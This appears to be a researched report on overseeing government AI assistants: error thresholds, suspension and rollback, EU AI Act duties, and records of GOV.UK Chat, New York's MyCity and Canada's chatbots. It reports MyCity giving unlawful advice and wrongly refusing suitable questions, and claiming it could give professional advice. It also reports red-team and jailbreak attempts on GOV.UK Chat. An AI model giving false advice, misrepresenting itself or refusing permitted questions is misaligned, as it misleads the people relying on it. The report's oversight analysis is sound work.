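In January 2026, the advisory board's secretariat presented a draft revision that also listed cases where staff mistakenly enter confidential or personal information into an external system. The final list omits these cases. Ministries handle leaks of personal data under their existing procedures and coordinate with the people responsible for AI risk cases. Cases that are also security incidents generally follow the security procedure.

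Sending everything to the security team would not be enough. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% did not involve an attacker. The figure is old and covers only incidents that reached the media, so it may understate attacks. Still, most of the faults described so far, such as an outdated page, would not trigger a security alarm. In the United States, NIST's *AI Incident Management* sets out plans for separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction. They focus on harm to national security and public safety, so they may not help much with a wrong benefit deadline.

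### The European Union's duties and dates

The EU AI Act goes further than DS-920 by making some duties legally binding and setting deadlines. As adopted in 2024, it requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider (the body that supplies it). Providers must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance. They must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to health or property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Reports are generally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, and sooner for the most serious incidents, such as a death.

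Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. High-risk duties for providers and users now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but enforcement cannot start until countries set up those authorities.

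White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay slightly more narrowly, as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. The provider's duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents are in Chapter IX, so the delay may not cover them. A supplier that plans to wait until December 2027 to report incidents should check the amended text first.

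Whether a benefits assistant is high-risk depends on what it does. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* identifies stand-alone high-risk systems as those listed in Annex III. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules probably falls outside this category. One that asks about a person's circumstances and tells them whether they qualify comes much closer to it, even if an official makes the formal decision later.

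### Switching off a topic, a model or the whole service

Suspending the whole assistant is rarely the best first response. If the fault affects only claim deadlines, staff can switch off answers about deadlines and leave the rest running. Japan AISI recommends containing the smallest possible part of the system. It warns that operators who can't isolate a fault tend to shut down everything, for example when they can't find and remove the one indexed file that contains personal information. Its guidance is a conceptual framework illustrated by invented scenarios, so there is no evidence yet of how much downtime this approach saves.

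Returning to an earlier model makes sense when a rise in abnormal answers began with an update and the old version does better on the replayed questions. It won't help if the cause is an outdated page. Staff should roll back only the part that changed, since restoring last year's search index along with last year's model would bring back "£80 a week". They also have to restore the detector's old cut-off with the old model, because scores may differ between versions.

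The whole assistant should stop if it reveals personal data and staff can't immediately close the leak, or if a serious fault affects many topics and nobody can find the cause. It should probably also stop if the checks have failed and the agency can no longer tell what answers people are getting.

Less extreme cases require a comparison between the harm of leaving the assistant on and the harm to people who lose it. Let a be the share of answers on a topic that are abnormal, H the average harm from an abnormal answer, and B the benefit of a normal answer compared with whatever people would use instead. Switching off the topic is better when

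a × H > (1 − a) × B

which rearranges to

a > B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a wrong deadline costs someone £109 on average, and a correct answer saves someone £10 worth of waiting on the phone. The agency should then switch off the AI's answers on that topic if more than 10 ÷ 119, or about 8%, of them are abnormal.

When an alarm comes, the agency seldom knows the true share of abnormal answers. Suppose 5% of deadline answers are abnormal in ordinary operation, and the suspected fault would raise this to 30%. If q is the probability that the fault is real, the expected share is 5% + 25% × q, which passes the 8% threshold when q is above 12%. Staff should then switch off deadline answers while they investigate, even if the alarm is probably false.

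The result changes if the agency has closed its telephone line. A correct answer might then be worth £50, because some people would have no other way to find the deadline, and the threshold would rise to 50 ÷ 159, or 31%. Switching off the topic would then do more harm than good even if the agency were certain that 30% of the answers were wrong.

The £109 average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. One person in ten loses £1,092, while suspension slightly inconveniences many people. An agency could reasonably choose a lower threshold for that reason.

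The best way to make early suspension practical is to prepare a substitute. If deadline questions make up 20% of traffic, switching off answers to them affects 2,000 questions a day. If half of the people asking phone instead and each call takes six minutes, the helpline needs another 100 staff hours a day, or more than 13 people. A plain page that takes the deadline from the reference table would spare many of them the call. The page would also have to be in Bengali and other languages the assistant's users need.

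### Who can stop it, and what the contract needs

DS-920 puts the chief AI officer and the official who runs the system in charge of the response, but does not state which of them may suspend the system. The American memorandum M-25-21 requires a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, but leaves the agency to name the person who may suspend it.

That person should be on duty whenever the assistant is running and should be able to suspend it without permission. An unnecessary two-hour suspension is annoying, but if the decision waits over a weekend, the assistant could give wrong deadlines to hundreds of people. Restarting it should be harder. The assistant should first have to pass the replayed questions. The head of policy should then have to agree as well as the head of service, who has a reason to want the assistant back quickly.

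These measures fail if only the supplier can operate the switch. Under DS-920's contract checklist, the supplier's duty to contain and correct faults also covers risk cases, and ministries should get the supplier's agreement in advance to an audit if necessary. The supplier should also provide, within reasonable limits, the data needed to find the cause, which may include training data and algorithms. The procurement checklist suggests the ability to switch immediately to another version or model, and a separate control channel that keeps working when the system fails. Both belong to a requirement that is standard only for systems that need high reliability, and a benefits assistant should count as one.

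Australia's standard also expects rollback and business continuity plans, according to Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*. For a rollback to work, the old model has to exist, and suppliers often retire old versions. The benefits agency's contract could require the supplier to:

- keep the previous version available for at least 90 days after an update
- complete a switch to it within one hour of a request, at any time of day
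- give 60 days' notice before retiring any version in use
- let the agency suspend the service at once without a penalty
- preserve the logs and settings from the period of the fault

The last item prevents a familiar dispute over what caused a failure. In one of Japan AISI's hypothetical scenarios, a company's AI agent ships goods without authorisation. The developer insists that the model is normal, the system's provider blames an unexpected command, and nobody has the records to settle the dispute.

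The agency should rehearse a suspension and a rollback at least twice a year, with real staff and outside office hours. It may find that the duty officer's password has expired or that the old model no longer works with the current search index. Both problems are much easier to fix before 2,000 people a day are asking about their deadlines.

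## What deployed government assistants show

The invented benefits assistant has a known error rate, a full log and reviewers who read its flags. Governments publish much less about the assistants they run, often just an accuracy figure and a short description of the checks. The British government's GOV.UK Chat has one of the fullest public records, because its developers tested it for more than two years and wrote about most stages.

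### How GOV.UK Chat got its criteria

In 2023 the GOV.UK team built a prototype assistant on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and tested it in five phases. The first three were inside government, the fourth involved a dozen users, and the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK, but gives no accuracy percentage. Experts also found a few hallucinations, mostly in replies to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

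Part of the problem was that the system processed whole web pages, and when a page was too long for the model, the user got no answer. Later versions split each page into sections at its headings.

The team then set six criteria, which the Government Digital Service lists as groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability (consistent performance and answers), and reputational safety (avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate content). Each new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others, so the team could not raise accuracy just by refusing hard questions.

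Three kinds of evaluation apply the criteria:

- Automated evaluation runs test questions through the system and scores the results, partly with LLM judges.
- Manual evaluation has experts read logged conversations and red teams attack the system.
- Live monitoring tracks the service in use and flags possible safety and quality problems for staff to review.

The GOV.UK Chat team worked with specialists from HMRC, the UK's tax authority, on the manual scoring, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Content designers wrote example answers to compare with the model's. The team's testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, can use Amazon's Nova models to judge answers written by Anthropic's Claude. Using a judge from a different model family should reduce any bias toward the judge's own style.

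Guardrails check both the question and the finished answer, and the second check makes the service harder to speed up. In testing, users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. They liked a version that showed the text as the model wrote it, but the team would have to redesign some guardrails to offer that safely.

### The two larger pilots

The team ran two public pilots after the 2023 experiment. Most figures in this table come from *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*.

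| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or reported start | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Where people found it | Selected business pages on GOV.UK | A test version of the GOV.UK app |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers people reviewed | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
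| Main models | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The team reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, and credits both its data scientists and better models. Because the models, the search, the instructions and the range of topics all changed, the two percentages can't show how much any one change helped.

The survey results are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. In the app pilot, 73% of 45 respondents found the tool useful, compared with nearly 70% of 157 respondents in the 2023 survey. The pilot figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because the sample was so small, so the surveys can't show whether users noticed any improvement in accuracy.

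The team also counted 508 attempts to make the system produce inappropriate or harmful answers, and reported that the guardrails stopped all of them. If these attempts were typical of future ones, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.6% (3 ÷ 508). But attackers change their methods, and the count includes only the attempts that someone recognised. According to the Government Digital Service's transparency record, outside testers found the tool resilient but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

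### What the 90% leaves unexplained

Chance accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty in the 90% figure, and the definition of an inaccurate answer matters more. If the figure comes from the 1,338 questions in the app pilot, the margin of error from chance is about 1.6 percentage points.

The assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The team explains that the inaccurate answers "often" covered some parts of a question but not others, but it has not published how many were merely incomplete and how many contained a false statement. The share of all answers containing a false statement would be about 1% if nine in ten inaccurate answers were merely incomplete, and 5% if half were.

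Even the split would not show how serious the errors were, since some omissions harm people far more than others. A more useful figure would be the share of answers that could make someone lose money or a benefit, which are those at level 2 or above on the severity scale for the benefits assistant.

The reported answer rate for in-scope questions is 88%, so 12% got no answer. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only questions that the tool answered, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) received a fully accurate answer. The team added clarifying questions after the web pilot because the tool had sometimes failed to answer ambiguously worded questions.

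The published descriptions also don't include the score at which live monitoring flags an answer, the share of answers it flags, or how many flags are correct. Staff should get flags "in a timely manner", but an outsider can't tell how soon that is.

The transparency record's entry on human review describes users checking the linked pages themselves. Staff also review answers, but users are expected to make the final check, and they bear the loss from an error.

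### GOV.UK Chat since its wider opening

On 26 March 2026 the team made the tool available to users of the GOV.UK app without advertising it. The Government Digital Service says that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch in May. It reports the "same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. At the pilot's rates, 15,000 in-scope questions would have produced about 1,300 inaccurate answers. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, all of whom could choose to use the tool, so the number of people using it could grow a great deal.

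Outsiders soon found errors. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that Dan Neidle, founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit, but parents lose eligibility at a £100,000 threshold. A parent who believed the chatbot could accept another small rise and lose the support.

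This is a critical claim about eligibility, and a check against the right GOV.UK page should reject it. The published description of the live guardrail mentions language, tone, quality and unwanted advice, but not a separate check of each fact, so a polite false statement could pass. The logs should show whether the search missed the page with the limit or the model misinterpreted it.

Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot's answer depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this answer "stupid" because the tax doesn't apply to a MacBook. The chatbot had apparently brought in a real rule that did not fit the case.

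Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* gives a subtler example. Asked whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the chatbot said no. Tax starts just above that amount, so the answer is correct, but it could mislead someone trying to work out when deductions begin. The answer would pass a groundedness check, but a completeness check could require it to state where tax starts.

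These examples show the kinds of mistake that a single accuracy figure combines, but they can't give an error rate because the people who chose them were looking for weak points. The GOV.UK team avoids fixes aimed at specific questions and looks for changes that work across the whole service. That is sensible for the search and the model, but a known false statement about eligibility also needs an immediate correction.

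Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, defended the tool as "much more accurate than the human context". Testing that claim would mean giving call-centre staff the same questions and grading both sets of answers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another minister, Baroness Lloyd, had told Parliament in March that the team assessed the tool through user testing and independent evaluation, but her answer contained no accuracy figure.

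GOV.UK Chat does not offer translation, because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers are accurate. This avoids errors that nobody has measured, but it leaves people who read little English with less help. In August 2026 the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

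In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 29 March 2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate by source of income. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which city law forbids, and could not state the minimum wage correctly.

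An accuracy test would have been the most reliable way to catch these answers. The law is clear on whether an employer may keep tips, so staff could have put that rule in a reference table with others that businesses often ask about, tested the chatbot against it, and accepted no errors. Even a 30-question test would have had a 96% chance of revealing at least one error if the chatbot got just one in ten such questions wrong.

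Other criteria would have been less dependable. A groundedness check should have flagged the answer about tips if the retrieved pages contradicted it or didn't mention the subject, but the check relies on those pages being right. A filter for offensive language would have passed a polite answer. User ratings could also have missed the error, because some employers might have rated the answer highly.

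Repeating questions could have caught some of the errors made by New York City's chatbot. A lawyer asked it whether tenants could withhold rent if their landlord made no repairs, and it told him they could not. Reporters then asked the same question twice and got very different replies from his, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The replies may have differed because of randomness or because the city was changing the system at the time.

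The city kept the chatbot online and made its warnings more prominent, adding text that told visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. The city could instead have switched off questions about labour and housing law until the chatbot passed a test on them.

New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists technical changes that followed: several rounds of revisions to the chatbot's instructions and settings in April, a move to GPT-4 Turbo in May and another to GPT-4o in June. In August the city added question classification and more figures to its metrics dashboard. The report counts only 16 questions or complaints about the whole business site in 2024, the year reporters showed that its chatbot was giving unlawful advice.

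citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024) summarises a September hearing at which Commissioner Fraser confirmed to the city council that the city collected accuracy data. A month later, another official, Alex Foard, told the council that errors had fallen, but he had no figures with him and could not describe the testing before launch. citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024) records his explanation that he was not the tool's "business owner" and that its owners had to judge how effective it was. A named owner with published figures could have answered the council's questions immediately.

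### Three versions of MyCity's error rate

In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), the city's technology office told auditors that more than 95% of answers were accurate, but it had divided by the number of prompts recorded rather than the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked gives weekly accuracy rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

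Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 930 of them, and 884 answers are accurate. Accuracy is then 95% for recorded questions but 88% for all questions. In calculating its figure, the city also excluded answers that its staff had marked as having "Room for Improvement", so its standard was probably looser than GOV.UK Chat's.

The two sides also disagreed about feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 of the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors calculated that 71% of the ratings were negative. The city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors were right to object to that, but 71% is not an error rate either.

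By then many of the documented faults were wrongful refusals. One city report found that, of 48 questions the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23, including some about childcare. When people asked about suitable topics, such as rubbish collection and cash assistance, it replied that it had information only about New York City government. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that after the 2024 revelations the city appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. Stricter limits may have reduced unlawful advice while increasing refusals, but the city published no figures that would show whether this happened.

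In their own tests, the auditors found that wording also affected the answers. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when they moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. A set of matched questions would have measured the difference.

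The city's August report had recorded no inconsistent answers. That is unsurprising if staff read each logged answer once, because they would rarely see the same question answered twice. The auditors recommended structured testing for such faults. The city replied that it already did this, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. The city had removed it by 4 February, 22 months after the first report of unlawful advice. A budget gap and press coverage ended the service, and there is no sign that officials had a cut-off for deciding when to stop it.

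The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and it at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, but still contradicted other Trump claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Declining to discuss elections could be a reasonable limit on scope or a politically motivated refusal. To tell which, outsiders would need the written rule, the date it changed, and tests of whether it applies equally to both parties.

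### Canada's two assistants

Canada has tested AI Answers, an assistant that draws only on federal government websites. Canada.ca (2025, since updated) gives these results:

| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Web pages offering the assistant | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |

Experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions, a much larger share than most services could check in normal use. If they checked 30% in each trial, a rise from 95% to 96.7% would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The assistant also appeared on many more pages in the last trial, so people may have asked easier questions. The results are encouraging but not firm evidence that the system improved between trials.

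The Canadian Digital Service (2025) reports accuracy by language, which few services do. Experts and government departments evaluated 800 questions and found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French. A one-point gap could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size.

According to a Government of Canada presentation, AI Answers divides its work among several small agents and checks each answer for accuracy, bias and harm before the user sees it. It then continuously monitors accuracy and consistency. The service is expected to launch in the 2026–27 financial year, according to guidance on Canada.ca.

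The Canada Revenue Agency's older chatbot, Charlie, which originally followed fixed rules, has a weaker record. The auditor general found that it gave correct information about a third of the time (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025). Charlie answered two of the six test questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five (Particle.news, *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*). With so few questions, Charlie's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

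Charlie is unusual in having a known accuracy threshold. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the chatbot met a threshold of 70% in internal testing, which is a low standard for tax information. Over the more than 18 million questions people have asked Charlie, that threshold would allow about 5.4 million wrong answers.

In November 2025 the agency replaced the rules with generative AI, which scored about 90% in tests before release. The agency said it could not confirm accuracy in live use without reviewing every interaction, but grading 400 random answers would estimate it to within about three percentage points.

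The audit also provides a comparison with human staff, which is missing in Britain. Auditors phoned the agency's contact centres with general questions. Staff accurately answered 17% of those about individual tax and just over 54% of those about business tax or benefits, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information*. Staff did much better on questions about a caller's own account. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average in 2024–25.

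Such figures help an agency judge what people would lose if it switched an assistant off. But Canada's results come from one agency and do not support Murray's claim about staff in Britain.

### Comparing the services

| Service | Criteria | Published cut-off | Who reviews answers | Reported error rate | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Six, including groundedness and completeness | None | Subject experts and the GOV.UK team, with automated judges | 10%, including incomplete answers | Monitoring flags answers for staff, with no stated time limit |
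| MyCity | Accuracy, hallucination and consistency | None | City staff, in weekly reports | Under 5% by the city's count; 7% to 15% by the auditors' | Staff list high- and medium-priority issues |
| AI Answers | Accuracy, with automatic checks for bias and harm | None given with the trial results | Experts working with departments | 3.3% in the latest trial | Continuous evaluation, with no stated time limit |
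| Charlie, fixed rules | Accuracy | 70% | Agency testers, then outside auditors | Four of six audit questions | Not reported |
| Charlie, generative | Accuracy | Not reported | Agency testers before release | About 10% before release; live rate unknown | Not reported |

The error rates in the table cannot be used to rank the services, because each operator decided what to count. GOV.UK Chat's 10% includes answers that left something out, while MyCity's lower figure came from a narrower set of questions and a looser standard. AI Answers may be the most accurate service, or its graders may have been more lenient about omissions.

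Operators could fix much of this by publishing four numbers together: questions asked, questions answered, answers graded, and graded answers at each level of severity. Within one country, auditors could also put the same questions to an assistant, the call centre and a general chatbot. They would need far more than six questions, because they would have to grade about 680 answers from each service to have an 80% chance of telling 90% accuracy from 85%.
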